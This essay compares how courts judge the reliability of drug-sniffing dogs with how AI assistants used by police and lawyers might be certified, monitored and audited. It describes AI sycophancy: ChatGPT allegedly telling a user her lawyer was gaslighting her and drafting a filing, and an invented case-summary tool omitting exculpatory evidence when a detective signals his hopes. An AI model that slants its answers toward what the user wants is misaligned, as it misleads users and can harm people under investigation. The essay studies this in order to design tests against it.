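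Rich finds drug dogs a more useful comparison for algorithms than profiles, although profiles look like the closest match and the comparison with dogs is imperfect. One famous drug-courier profile included paying for air tickets in cash, staying briefly in a city known as a source of drugs, and checking no luggage. A judge assesses a profile by asking whether its facts really suggest a crime. Rich argues that this method would fail with an algorithm, which might rely on cash payment and a lack of luggage because they predict a lot together, even though each predicts little alone. People may be unable to explain why, and a judge who demanded an explanation might reject an accurate prediction as illogical while overlooking errors in the algorithm's training data. A court cannot inspect a dog's reasoning either, so it asks how well the dog performs.

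However, the reasoning in *Harris* is persuasive mainly because the assessor knows the right answers, and the comparison fails where an AI system's assessor does not. A dog's assessor can hide heroin in one car, leave nine empty, and know the right answer for all ten. Nobody can assemble a test set of people whose guilt is known in the same way, so developers must test a crime-predicting program on past police cases, in which undetected crimes count as innocence. The Supreme Court found the same fault in field records. The comparison does hold for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, because an assessor can make recordings of known people.

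Other scholars object to relying on a prediction even when it is accurate. Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, points out that courts have consistently refused to treat a bare statistical likelihood as suspicion of a particular person when humans produced the statistics. Berman argues that courts should not accept it from a machine merely because the machine is more accurate. A dog has an advantage here because it smells the air around the car in question, whereas a prediction rests on how other people with similar characteristics behaved. Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, asks what purpose judges serve when they review a search. If their job is only to reduce errors, a machine could in theory do it as well or better, but if it also serves other goals, a good test score is not enough.

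Courts have come closest to applying *Harris* to software in cases about Google's scans for images of child sexual abuse. When an employee confirms that an image is illegal, Google calculates a hash, a string of characters derived from the file, and looks for the same hash in users' files. In 2015 two attachments from William Miller's Gmail account matched. Google reported them automatically, without any employee opening them, and a Kentucky detective then viewed them without a warrant.

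EPIC (2018) filed a brief in Miller's appeal arguing, as it had in *Harris*, that a search is unreasonable if the government cannot establish that the technique behind it is reliable. EPIC's page on the case, *United States v. Miller*, explains that a file hash changes if a single bit of the file changes, so a match shows that two files are identical. An image hash is designed to match pictures that have been slightly altered, so it can also match files that differ. Google had called its hash a "digital fingerprint" without saying which kind it was, and neither Google nor the government had produced the algorithm.

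The Sixth Circuit nevertheless upheld the convictions in *United States v. William Miller* (2020). The legal question differed from the one in *Harris*. Police may examine what a private party has already examined if they are virtually certain to learn nothing new, and the judges thought a hash match gave that certainty. They cited *Harris* for the idea that a defendant could presumably challenge a specific program even if the general technology is sound. But Miller bore the burden of proof and had not challenged the reliability of hashing in the trial court. The judges therefore accepted evidence about hashing in general, including a figure from another case of 1 in 9.2 quintillion for the chance of a coincidental match. They did not decide whether such a scan is legally like a dog's sniff.

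The government had to show less in *Miller* than in *Harris*. Florida produced logs of Aldo's own performance, while the figures in *Miller* did not come from a test of Google's own program. Other judges have been more cautious. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected the private-search argument for a match that nobody at Google had viewed. In 2026, the D.C. Circuit noted that a matching file may not be identical to the known image.

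Even if courts accept hash matching because it passed a test, that would be a poor precedent for language models. A hash program calculates the same result from the same file whatever the investigator hopes to find, while a language model's answer can depend on how the investigator words the question. Under *Harris*, a cue or an unfamiliar setting is a special circumstance that may undermine a generally reliable dog's alert. Such circumstances are routine for a chatbot that thousands of people use, each with their own theory of the case. Passing a test of neutrally worded questions could at most support a presumption that the chatbot's answers to such questions are reliable.

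### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The nearest AI counterpart to a dog's certificate is the conformity assessment required by the European Union's AI Act. It applies to "high-risk" systems, including police tools for evaluating the reliability of evidence and many AI systems in medical devices. A provider must show that such a system meets requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness before selling it. For most stand-alone systems, including most police tools, the provider does the assessment itself. This is a weaker safeguard than assessment by an outside examiner, though Aldo's weekly exercises were also a self-assessment.

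Under the Act, too, the authorities presume that a system that follows the official European technical standards meets the requirements those standards cover. This presumption is about the product's compliance with the law and does not show a court that any particular answer is likely to be right.

None of this is compulsory yet. The original deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. An amending regulation postponed it, taking effect on 27 July 2026 according to *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, which carries the announcement of the political deal,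 lists law enforcement among the uses covered by the earlier date. It says the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards would be in place first.

The Act does not specifically require providers to test whether users influence a system's answers. Providers must test their systems against performance measures that they have set in advance, and must design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the temptation to rely too much on the output. Over-reliance is a different problem from sycophancy, in which the user influences the system. The duty to manage foreseeable risks could still cover sycophancy. For instance, the provider of a tool that assesses witness statements ought to consider whether the tool favours the detective's theory. But the Act does not prescribe a paired-prompt test or set a limit on how far answers may shift, so unless the technical standards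 do, each provider will have to choose its own test and pass mark.

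## The view that performance in real use must be shown

On a stricter view, passing a test is not enough, and whoever relies on the assistant must also show how well it has performed in real use. The Florida Supreme Court took this view in 2011, when it ruled by five votes to one that the search of Clayton Harris's truck was unlawful. After the US Supreme Court reversed the ruling, the Florida judges withdrew their opinion, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*, a summary of the later decision. The opinion is no longer law, but it sets out the argument for field records in detail.

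### What Florida required

The Florida Supreme Court's *Clayton Harris v. State of Florida* required the State to produce the dog's training and certification records and explain what they meant. The State also had to produce the dog's field record, including unconfirmed alerts, and evidence of the handler's training and experience and anything else the officer knew about the dog's reliability. The trial judge would weigh all the evidence together. The court set no minimum success rate.

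Aldo's paperwork illustrated why a certificate was not enough. Neither Florida nor the country had a uniform standard for drug dogs, so "certified" meant little by itself. Aldo's certificate listed what he had found, such as 28 grams of marijuana and 5 grams of methamphetamine, but not whether anyone had hidden the drugs or whether the tester knew where they were. He received a grade of "satisfactory" every time in his training log, and nobody explained whether a dog could earn that grade while alerting to empty cars. In a typical exercise, Wheetley might put drugs in six to eight cars out of ten. A dog that alerted at every car would have been right 60% to 80% of the time.

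The court compared a dog to a police informant. Officers who rely on an informant usually tell the judge how many of the informant's earlier tips proved correct, and the court saw no reason to require less evidence about a dog, which nobody can cross-examine. It also mattered that police keep the records and can choose not to make them, as Wheetley did when he logged only the alerts that led to arrests. Under the Florida rule, a gap in the records counted against the State, whereas the US Supreme Court's rule leaves the defendant to find the weakness.

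Cueing was one of the court's reasons for looking beyond the certificate. The judges quoted Myers's warning that even a good dog can respond to a well-meaning handler's unconscious signals, and that some handlers may cue a dog on purpose to justify a search they already want. Trainers can counter this with exercises in which neither the dog nor the handler knows where the drugs are, but Wheetley had hidden the drugs for Aldo's exercises himself. However, the court did not require blind testing. A field record cannot replace such testing, because a good record may reflect only the handler's skill at judging drivers.

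Chief Justice Charles Canady dissented, arguing that an officer needs only reasonably trustworthy information and that courts could use the new list to insist on almost infallible dogs. The majority denied this. Five months later, in *Marvin Joe v. State*, a Florida appeal court held that the State had satisfied the list.

In the US Supreme Court, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the ACLU supported Harris, arguing that a test in a controlled setting does not fully show how a dog will work at a roadside. In one experiment they cited, adding more of an irrelevant smell raised one dog's false alert rate from under 10% to almost 60%. They also noted that pass marks ranged from 70% at the United States Police Canine Association to 100% at the US Customs Service. As for the burden on police, many departments already logged their dogs' results.

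### Whether a lingering smell is an error

Florida's lawyers replied that field records were meaningless, because a dog that alerts to residual odour has done its job. The US Supreme Court largely agreed, saying in a footnote to *Harris* that a dog recognises an odour, not a drug, and should alert whenever the scent is present, even if the drug has gone.

The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the ACLU answered that probable cause concerns what police will find when they search, not what was once there. Courts already refuse to rely on stale information, such as evidence that drugs were in a house many months earlier. By that standard, an alert to a smell that a valet left on a door handle is an error, even if the dog did what its trainers taught it.

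The arithmetic behind this view is right. If police find drugs after 40 of a team's 100 alerts, the next similar alert gives about a 40% chance of a find, whatever caused the other 60. The cause matters for judging how well the dog can smell. A dog that alerted to residual odour those 60 times has a good nose, while one that followed its handler's cues may not, but both lead to 60 searches that find no drugs. The find rate can still understate how useful alerts are, because searchers sometimes miss drugs and a search may produce other evidence of a drug crime, as it did in Harris's truck.

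Residual odour is also a convenient explanation, because it can account for any empty search. Justice Brody (2026), in *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt*, describes a dog named Payk that had alerted on seven cars in about two weeks. Police found drugs or other drug evidence in three, including Barritt's. Payk's handler, Deputy Stephen Craig, had an explanation for each of the other four. He had smelled marijuana in one. Another had several air fresheners and a driver with a history of marijuana use. The driver of the third said that a brother who used the car smoked marijuana, and a records search suggested that the people in the fourth had a long drug history.

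These explanations may be true, but they are weak evidence that Payk smelled anything. Testing them would require knowing how often the same things were true of cars on which Payk did not alert, and there were only two of those in the period. If Craig knew about a driver's drug history before the sniff, that knowledge could also have led him to expect an alert and so to cue one. HuffPost describes a similar pattern in other police reports. After 38 alerts, or 27.9% of those that led to a fuller search, the officer recorded finding no drugs. In most of these reports he also noted, in remarks nobody can verify, that the people in the car seemed to be under the influence of drugs or had admitted using them regularly.

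How often dogs alert to residue depends partly on their training. The US Customs Service taught its dogs to ignore residue, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and ACLU. One unnamed trainer told HuffPost that police dogs could learn to alert only to a significant quantity of drugs, but believed that most departments preferred dogs that gave them legal cover for a search. If such training works, departments that do not use it are choosing to accept more fruitless searches.

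The Idaho Supreme Court upheld the search of Barritt's car. To keep his certificate, Payk had to find every hidden drug with no false alerts, and Barritt had not challenged that test. The judges added that probable cause does not depend on what a search finds. That is true of the search of Barritt's own car, but Craig already knew the results of the six earlier searches when he opened the door. A better objection to Barritt's argument is that seven searches are very few. By the usual 95% standard, three finds in seven are compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 82%.

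### What larger field records show

Illinois has more data because a 2003 law made police record their traffic stops. The law was meant to find out whether officers were stopping black and Hispanic drivers because of their skin colour (Pew Charitable Trusts, *Racial Profiling Laws Yield Data but Few Changes*, 2011). *Tribune analysis* (Hinkel and Mahr, 2011) used three years of these data from suburban departments near Chicago. Police found drugs or paraphernalia after 44% of all dog alerts, but after only 27% of alerts on cars with Hispanic drivers. In the department with the most alerts, they found something after 32% of all alerts. In another department, they did so after only 8% of alerts on Hispanic drivers.

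The gap has at least two possible causes. Handlers may be more likely to expect drugs when the driver is Hispanic, and so cue their dogs. Or officers may use the dog on weaker grounds when the driver is Hispanic, so that a smaller share of those cars contain drugs. The 44% chance of a find after an alert for drivers overall is odds of about 0.79 to 1, and the 27% chance for Hispanic drivers is odds of about 0.37 to 1, roughly half as high. Cueing could produce this gap by halving the likelihood ratio, and weaker grounds could produce it by halving the odds before the sniff.

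The published percentages cannot separate handlers' influence on the dogs from differences in the base rate, meaning how often the cars checked contained drugs. Campaigners have suggested both causes. ACLU of Illinois' *Drug sniffing dogs are wrong more right* repeats a warning that leading a dog round a car too many times can produce an alert where there are no drugs. An ACLU lawyer quoted in The National Memo, discussing later Illinois data, said officers needed more suspicion before they sought to search white drivers, which would make the base rate differ between white drivers and others.

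In 2006, the New South Wales Ombudsman, an independent Australian watchdog, published a review of two years of police work with drug dogs. The dogs mostly sniffed people in public places, and police searched almost everyone a dog alerted to. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and ACLU report that only 26% of the 10,211 alerts led to drugs. The rate for individual dogs ranged from 7% to 56%, although all were the same breed, had the same training and took an accuracy test every three months. Some of that spread may reflect where each dog worked, since a dog at a music festival may meet more drugs than one at a railway station. Even so, a judge who knew only that a dog had passed the test could not have known whether its alerts were usually right or almost always wrong. The Ombudsman concluded that an alert alone did not justify even a reasonable suspicion that the person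 was carrying drugs at the time.

Later counts are similar. In 2011, New South Wales police found no drugs after about 80% of 14,102 alerts. In Illinois, State Police found no contraband in half of their 2013 searches that involved dogs, according to an ACLU report on the official data. The Illinois figures depend on what officers chose to report about their own stops. The Australian figures may not apply to cars, because they concern people in crowds, who may pick up smoke from strangers. Like Raptor's record, these find rates do not give a hit rate or a false alert rate.

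### A dog that nearly always alerts

A field record is more useful if it shows how often the dog alerts as well as how often police find drugs after an alert. Chief Judge Wood (2015), in *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, gives both figures for a dog named Lex. Officers in Bloomington, Illinois, stopped Larry Bentley's car in 2010 and found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine after Lex alerted. Lex alerted on 93% of the cars he sniffed, and police found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts. His handler gave him a rubber hose stuffed with a sock every time he alerted in the field, which Wood thought a terrible way to promote accuracy. The head of the institute that trained Lex disliked the 93% figure but said that police called Lex only when they already suspected drugs.

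The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless accepted Lex's alert as support for probable cause. The trial judge had heard evidence from both sides, as *Harris* requires, and Wood considered 59.5% high enough even without *Harris*. Other appeals courts had accepted rates of 57% and 43%. Wood warned against a "race to the bottom" and said courts might exclude evidence in future if police did not train their dogs better.

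The two rates together suggest that Lex's alerts added very little information. If they describe the same sniffs and police found all the drugs, Lex would alert on 93 out of 100 cars, and about 55 of those would contain drugs. If the other seven cars were all clean, an alert raised the probability of drugs from about 55% to 59.5%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If any of the seven contained drugs, the ratio was lower. The high find rate came almost entirely from the officers' choice of cars.

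A 59.5% chance of finding drugs is high, whether it comes from the dog or from the officers. But the government had conceded that the officers lacked probable cause without the alert. Wood thought the government might have conceded this too quickly, since Bentley had changed his story and was carrying $1,699 in cash after saying he had a couple of hundred dollars. If the officers did lack probable cause without it, the alert made the search lawful while raising the chance of a find by about four percentage points. A court that relies on field records should therefore ask what share of sniffs end in an alert, as well as what share of alerts end in a find.

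### How a defendant gets the records

Bentley's lawyers had Lex's figures, but other defendants have to go to court to get figures for the dogs in their cases. In October 2021, police in Boise, Idaho, stopped Shawna Pendleton because her car's registration had expired. A dog named Edo alerted within seconds, and officers found methamphetamine, marijuana and other drugs. Pendleton's lawyer had collected videos of Edo's earlier sniffs, which showed him going straight to the door handles, sniffing briefly and looking to his handler, Officer Tad Miller, for confirmation. The defence expert, Jerry Potter, wanted more records to find out whether Edo had learned to alert at every car or was responding to something Miller did.

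The trial judge watched the videos and said it was not obvious that the dog was working. He ordered the State to hand over four months of videos of Edo's sniffs, with the handler's reports and the reports of any searches that followed. Justice Moeller (2023) upheld the order in *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton*. Dawson (2023) reports in *Idaho Supreme Court rules the state must give drug dog records to defendant* that the court was unanimous. Moeller reasoned that *Harris* had limited the weight of field records but had not barred defendants from seeing them. The State had offered no evidence that producing the records would be burdensome, and federal prosecutors in Idaho routinely gave defence lawyers about a year of such records.

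Some federal courts are less willing to order the release of field records. Moeller notes that courts in the Eighth Circuit have refused unless the defendant can cast doubt on the particular alert. Pendleton could do so because her lawyer already had videos of other sniffs. A defendant without such videos may need the field records themselves to cast that doubt.

*Barritt* later narrowed the decision. Brody explained that Edo's records mattered because the videos raised doubts about whether he was smelling anything, not because of how often police found drugs. A defendant in Idaho can therefore use the field record to argue that a dog is not really sniffing, but a low find rate alone will not defeat an unchallenged certificate.

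After the 2023 decision, Pendleton argued that Edo was unreliable and that the dog had trespassed by touching her car with his nose. The trial judge ruled for her on the trespass and postponed the question of reliability. On 14 October 2026 the Idaho Supreme Court reversed that ruling and sent the case back. Justice Bevan (2026) recounts in the court's second *Pendleton* opinion that Miller regards a sharp turn of the head towards him as Edo's final alert. Potter had described what seems to be the same movement as a search for confirmation. Five years after the stop, no court had decided whether Edo was reliable or which description of the movement was right.

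### Monitoring police AI after release

Laperruque (2026), in *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?*, makes a similar argument about software. Police can now buy AI systems that draft reports from body-camera footage, summarise case files and suggest leads, and prosecutors can buy one that drafts charges. Laperruque, a policy advocate at the Center for Democracy & Technology, fears that sycophancy will distort this work. A draft report might make a use of force look justified, or a summary might support the detective's suspicion and leave out evidence that helps the defence. He calls for independent tests for sycophancy and "rigorous, ongoing vetting", and suggests it may be best for police to stop buying such tools for now.

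Laperruque reports no measurements of sycophancy in a police product. He argues from how language models learn to please their users, and from the resistance of vendors such as the face-recognition company Clearview AI to critical independent tests. His proposal would produce the missing measurements. Repeated testing is more important for software than for dogs in one respect, because a developer can replace the model behind a product overnight for every police force that uses it, and a test of the old version may not apply to the new one. In its brief to the Supreme Court in *Harris*, EPIC had already asked for background research and national standards to establish the reliability of future investigative techniques.

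Once its postponed rules on high-risk systems apply, the European Union's AI Act will require providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems will have to monitor them too. The monitoring duties do not cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities, so the provider of a case-summary tool may never see the cases in which the tool misled detectives, just as the Florida judges never saw a full record of Aldo's alerts on patrol. In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to keep monitoring high-impact AI after deployment, but its memorandum does not bind state or local police.

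Even a complete log would often lack the outcome. When a dog alerts, police search the car and soon know whether they have found drugs. If an AI summary leaves out a witness who saw a different suspect, its readers may never find out. A conviction does not show that the summary was accurate, because the prosecutor may have relied on the summary to obtain it. In some medical uses, doctors learn only some of the outcomes. A biopsy can confirm a tumour that a program has flagged, but doctors seldom take biopsies from patients whom the program has cleared, so they may learn of a missed tumour late or not at all.

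Software allows one check that is impossible with dogs. An auditor can run a paired-prompt test, putting a detective's real question to the system several times with the detective's theory and several times without it, on the same case file. If the answers differ consistently, the theory influenced them, and the auditor can establish this without knowing who committed the crime. Nobody can repeat Edo's sniff of Pendleton's car with a handler who expects nothing. To measure accuracy as well, the auditor would need cases in which independent evidence, such as later DNA testing, had established the correct answer. Such cases are rare and may not resemble the rest of a detective's work.

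## The view that the assistant must be kept from knowing the expected answer

Cues about the expected answer may already have influenced the assistant that a certificate or field record describes. Another approach is to keep those cues from the assistant. On this view, a certifying body should approve the procedure for using the assistant as well as the assistant itself, and a court should give an answer weight only if people followed that procedure.

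A cue can affect an answer only if it reaches the assistant or the person who interprets the assistant. People can give cues even when they try not to, as Pfungst found when he could not keep his head still in front of Clever Hans. But a handler who does not know which car is under suspicion cannot steer a dog towards it, even by accident. It is also easier to verify that a handler did not know the answer than that he behaved neutrally. A court can ask who laid out the samples and who was in the room, but nobody can measure afterwards how far a handler turned his shoulders.

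Standards for detection dogs apply this idea to tests, as in the definition in NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment*. The Dutch police also required that the handler not know the expected answer in real criminal cases.

### The Dutch scent line-ups

Police in the Netherlands and Texas have used scent line-ups, in which a dog compares the smell on an object from a crime scene with the smells of several people, one of whom is the suspect. *Detection Dog Lineup* (Hargreaves, 1996) describes the version that the Dutch police developed in 1993. The suspect and five plain-clothes detectives wash their hands with neutral soap, and each holds a clean steel pipe for five minutes. Officers roll a die to decide where the suspect's pipe goes in a row of six, and the person who lays out the pipes leaves the room. The handler brings in the dog, uses forceps to hold the object from the crime scene over its nose,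 and then leaves too. The dog sniffs along the row and either picks up the matching pipe or sits beside it and barks. Sometimes the police add a second row without the suspect's pipe, to check that the dog does not always pick one.

The row of six pipes gives an innocent suspect some protection even from a bad dog, provided that nobody near the dog knows the order. A dog that chose at random would pick the suspect's pipe one time in six. Suppose a better dog picks out guilty suspects in 80% of line-ups and innocent ones in one out of six, a likelihood ratio of 4.8. If the handler knew the order and stayed in the room, and the dog followed his signals toward the suspect's pipe half the time, it would pick out 90% of guilty suspects but also 58% of innocent ones, and the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

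Ministerie van Justitie's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie* (2007), a letter to parliament, explains that handlers in a joint training group from the north and east of the Netherlands had regularly known the order of their line-ups since September 1997. The line-ups were supposed to be blind, to stop handlers from unconsciously signalling to their dogs. According to DutchNews' *Police sniffer dog fraud went on longer, critical report was ignored* (2019), the practice came to light when a case against two muggers collapsed because two officers admitted that the line-up had not been blind. Prosecutors then declared 2,685 tests invalid.

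The Dutch police had a careful line-up procedure and certified each dog after a year's training and a series of tests, but neither safeguard helped because the paperwork was false. *K9 Fraud! Essential Reading for Handlers, Lawyers, and Judges* (2011), a review of a book by the dog trainers Resi Gerritsen and Ruud Haak, quotes them as saying that the official reports described every line-up as following the rules. The ministry announced that seven handlers would face prosecution for forgery. A judge who read one of these reports had no reason to ask what the handler knew. Certifying a procedure is therefore of little use without independent evidence that people followed it each time, such as continuous video and a sealed record of the line-up order.

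Nobody knows how many of the matches were wrong. A 1998 research report, which DutchNews says went unnoticed for two decades, covered 700 cases from before 1997. Dogs from the eastern force picked out the suspect in 74% of cases, compared with 51% in other forces, and one handler's rate was 86%. Cueing would produce such a gap, but so would using line-ups only in cases where the force already had strong evidence. The review of *K9 Fraud!* also describes a murder case in which a dog matched the victim's tax adviser to a knife. The Dutch Supreme Court later concluded that the knife was not the murder weapon, and a court then convicted the man again on DNA evidence. A cue could produce a match between the police's suspect and the wrong knife, but the match does not prove that the handler gave one.

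### What the Dutch courts did

Prosecutors stopped using the results in pending cases, and the minister endorsed that decision in a written exchange in parliament (Van Haersma Buma and Hirsch Ballin, 2007). Expatica reports that judges threw out some cases and acquitted some suspects. The Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, was responsible for closed cases and might have to re-examine about 1,600 of them, according to DutchNews' *Sniffer dog evidence under spotlight* (2007).

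The court set out its approach in April 2008 and applied it to a burglary in Zwolle in Hoge Raad (2009). It presumed that every line-up by this group between September 1997 and March 2006 had broken the rule, unless there were concrete signs to the contrary. The result of a line-up that broke the rule was not reliable enough to use, and the court assumed that the trial judge would have ignored it if he had known about the breach. The applicant did not have to show that the handler had influenced the dog. This is close to the reverse of *Harris*, in which an alert by a certified dog counts until the defence casts doubt on it.

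The court then asked whether the trial judge would probably have convicted on the remaining evidence. In the Zwolle case, a dog named Barry had matched the applicant's scent to a crowbar and a car seat. But police had also chased the car and found the stolen computers and screens in its boot. An expert had matched the crowbar to marks at the scene, and a housemate of two other suspects had seen the applicant get into the car that night. The court refused to reopen the case.

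The Hoge Raad also rejected most of the other applications it decided. By 1 January 2009 it had received 84 applications and decided 42, rejecting 38 and granting four in whole or in part. The rejections suggest that excluding a cued answer years later often makes no difference to the verdict. They do not show that the line-ups were sound, since an applicant could lose because the other evidence was strong enough.

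Blind line-ups might still have been unreliable, because hiding the expected answer from the handler does not ensure that a dog can match the scent of a hand to the scent on a crowbar. In Kuiken and Grapperhaus (2020), another parliamentary exchange, the minister said that the reliability of scent tests depended on several factors, which made the tests vulnerable. The Netherlands had not used them as evidence since 2011. The minister declined to order a new inquiry into the older cases.

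### Linear sequential unmasking

A fingerprint examiner cannot stay ignorant in quite the same way, because the comparison requires the suspect's print. Dror (2025) argues in *Biased and Biasing* that even information an examiner needs can distort the result if the examiner sees it too early. His example is the FBI's mistaken identification of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, from a fingerprint connected with the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Official investigators criticised the circular reasoning behind the error, in which features of the suspect's print influenced what examiners saw in the print from the scene.

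Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure for preventing this. *Unmasking* means showing the examiner more information, and *linear* means that the work goes from the evidence to the suspect and not back again. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the main steps, which for a fingerprint are:

1. The examiner sees only the print from the crime scene.
2. The examiner records its distinctive features before seeing any suspect's print.
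3. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
4. If the comparison changes the examiner's view of the first print, the examiner documents the change. The procedure limits which changes are allowed.

An expanded version covers other kinds of expert work. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that the expert leaves out irrelevant information and considers the rest in an order based on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. A pathologist, for instance, examines the body before learning anything else about the death.

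The case for the procedure rests partly on experiments that changed only the background story. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early one in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged. The researchers led them to believe either that the suspect had confessed or that he had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, though some of those changes might have happened anyway, since examiners do not always agree with themselves on a second look. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review by Cooper and Meterko that found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, in which expectations influenced the result.

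These experiments show that context can change a judgment, but they do not measure how much of the bias sequential unmasking removes. *Cognitive and human factors* also warns that bias among examiners probably has several causes, and recommends combining several methods to counter it. An examiner who works blind can still use a poor method, and a detective can still exaggerate a cautious report.

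A police force could use the same sequence with a drug dog. The officer who stopped the car would keep his reasons to himself until a handler who had not seen the driver had run the dog and recorded the result. However, the call itself can be a cue. If police send for a dog only when they suspect drugs, as the head of the institute that trained Lex said they did, the handler knows what they expect before he arrives. To hide their suspicions, police would also have to call the dog to some cars they did not suspect, which would take time and expose more drivers to false alerts.

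### ChatGPT and the lawyer's letter

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Agree*, a 2026 blog post, applies similar reasoning to chatbots. Its example is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit about legal help that ChatGPT allegedly gave to Graciela Dela Torre. In January 2024 she settled a disability insurance dispute with Nippon, and the court dismissed her case permanently. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, but he refused because she had signed a release giving up the claim. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT said yes. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a motion to reopen the case, which Nippon says ChatGPT drafted. She then filed dozens of other documents in two lawsuits.

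These are Nippon's allegations, and the case was still pending in federal court in Illinois when Kalish discussed it in October (*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, 2026). Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. It relies on a nineteenth-century statute about unlicensed individuals, although a 1917 statute bars corporations from providing legal services. The court could decide this claim without asking whether ChatGPT was sycophantic because, as the Stanford post points out, drafting the motion would count as practising law in Illinois either way.

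The post is more useful here for its account of how the conversation went wrong. A chatbot may explain the law in light of the user's facts and then apply it to her case. It is being sycophantic if it changes its assessment because of the conclusion she wants. It can then recommend action or draft a document based on that assessment. Agreement alone does not show sycophancy, since she may be right.

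The post proposes a test of "preference sensitivity" to find out whether the user's wishes affect the assessment. The evaluator pairs two prompts for the same neutral task, such as assessing the lawyer's letter. In one the user hints that she hopes the letter is wrong, and in the other she gives no hint. The evaluator compares the conclusions, confidence, legal authorities cited, treatment of unfavourable law and recommended action. The evaluator then changes a fact that should matter, for example by stating that she never signed the release, and checks how the answer changes.

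The evaluator repeats these steps many times and also over whole conversations, because a system can answer a single question well but drift towards the user's view later in a conversation. A refusal to engage counts as an answer, so a developer cannot pass by making the system avoid hard questions. The post presents this as a test to run before release and gives no results for ChatGPT or any other system. If a model fails, according to the post, the developer should hold it back or train it further, and should keep watching for the problem once the model is in use.

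### A paired-prompt test of a case summary

The same method works for police software. In this invented example, a detective asks an AI system to summarise a burglary file and list the evidence for and against a suspect named Reed. The file includes a record that places Reed's phone eight kilometres away at the time. An auditor prepares two versions of the request, identical except that one adds, "I hope this is enough to charge Reed." That sentence is only a cue, so it should not affect the list. The auditor runs each version 50 times, using a fresh session for each run. A colleague who does not know which version produced which summary then checks whether each summary mentions the phone record.

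Suppose 46 of the neutral summaries mention it (92%), but only 31 of the others do (62%). Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 15 and 45 percentage points, so the detective's hope has affected the summaries.

The auditor then replaces the record with one that places Reed's phone at the warehouse. The summaries should now list the new record as evidence against him, whatever the detective hopes. Another version where the detective hopes to rule Reed out would show whether the system also slants its summaries in his favour.

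Showing that a system is good takes more runs than showing that it is bad. If the phone record appeared in 92% of the runs in both sets of 50, a true difference of about 11 points in either direction would still be possible. Reducing that margin to five points would take about 230 runs of each version. Even then, the result would apply only to this file and this wording. To certify the product, an evaluator would need many files like the ones detectives use, and would have to set the largest acceptable difference before seeing any results.

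### Running it again without the expectation

The main difference from dogs is that an auditor can rerun software with the expectation removed. The Hoge Raad could not find out what Barry would have done if his handler had not known the order, so it needed a presumption. Hargreaves reports that Dutch police had used scent stored for up to three years, so they might have been able to repeat some line-ups. But the smell would have been older and the dog might have met it before. An auditor can copy the file exactly, delete the one sentence that states the expectation, and give the copy to the software in a new session with no memory of the first.

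A user's expectation is also easier to find than a dog handler's. A handler may reveal it by moving a millimetre, but a user's stated hope is text that an auditor can read and delete. A police force could routinely have the system answer a neutral question first, and save that answer before the detective adds a theory. This would apply linear sequential unmasking to software, and the saved answer would stop the detective from asking again until the system gave the answer they wanted.

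An auditor can rerun a request after the event only with access to the same version of the model and a record of everything the system received, including hidden instructions and earlier messages. Because a language model can give different answers to the same request, the auditor has to compare sets of answers. In the example, the hopeful request led to 38 omissions per 100 summaries and the neutral request to eight. If the detective's hope never caused the system to include the record, that hope caused about 30 of the 38 omissions, or nearly four in five. This is a better estimate than the Dutch courts could make about any line-up, but it does not prove that hope caused the omission in any particular summary.

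### Context, memory and contrary answers

Some people object that context is often evidence, so hiding it makes answers worse. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers the forensic version of this objection with Thompson's model, but that model concerns irrelevant context and does not settle how to handle relevant context, such as a doctor's well-founded suspicion. Sequential unmasking handles relevant context by delaying it. The doctor first submits only her findings and saves the answer, then adds her suspicion and checks what has changed. Someone must still decide what is relevant, and in a laboratory that should be a person who does not do the comparison. The delay can also take time that an emergency doctor does not have.

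A second difficulty is that the assistant may still learn the expected answer from other sources. A chatbot also responds to earlier messages in the conversation, and some products keep notes about the user from previous conversations. Deleting the last sentence of a request achieves little if the detective named a favourite suspect ten messages earlier. Starting a new session with the memory switched off removes these sources, but the documents may still reveal the theory, either because the folder is called "Reed prosecution" or because the detective uploaded only the statements that incriminate Reed. An auditor can rename the folder, but can restore the missing statements only if he or she knows they exist. The audit therefore has to cover the whole input, because a neutral request alone does not show that the system was blind.

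Someone who uses a chatbot alone has no colleague who can keep her hopes from it, so the Stanford post recommends safeguards inside the product. When a system is about to give individual advice or draft a document for filing, it should separate what the user asserts from what the record shows, and set out the arguments against her. If she mentions a deadline, a final judgment against her or an existing lawyer, it should stop and direct her to a licensed lawyer. According to the post, Dela Torre's conversation would have triggered both safeguards. Neither safeguard hides the user's hopes from the system, so an evaluator would still have to test whether those hopes influence its answers.

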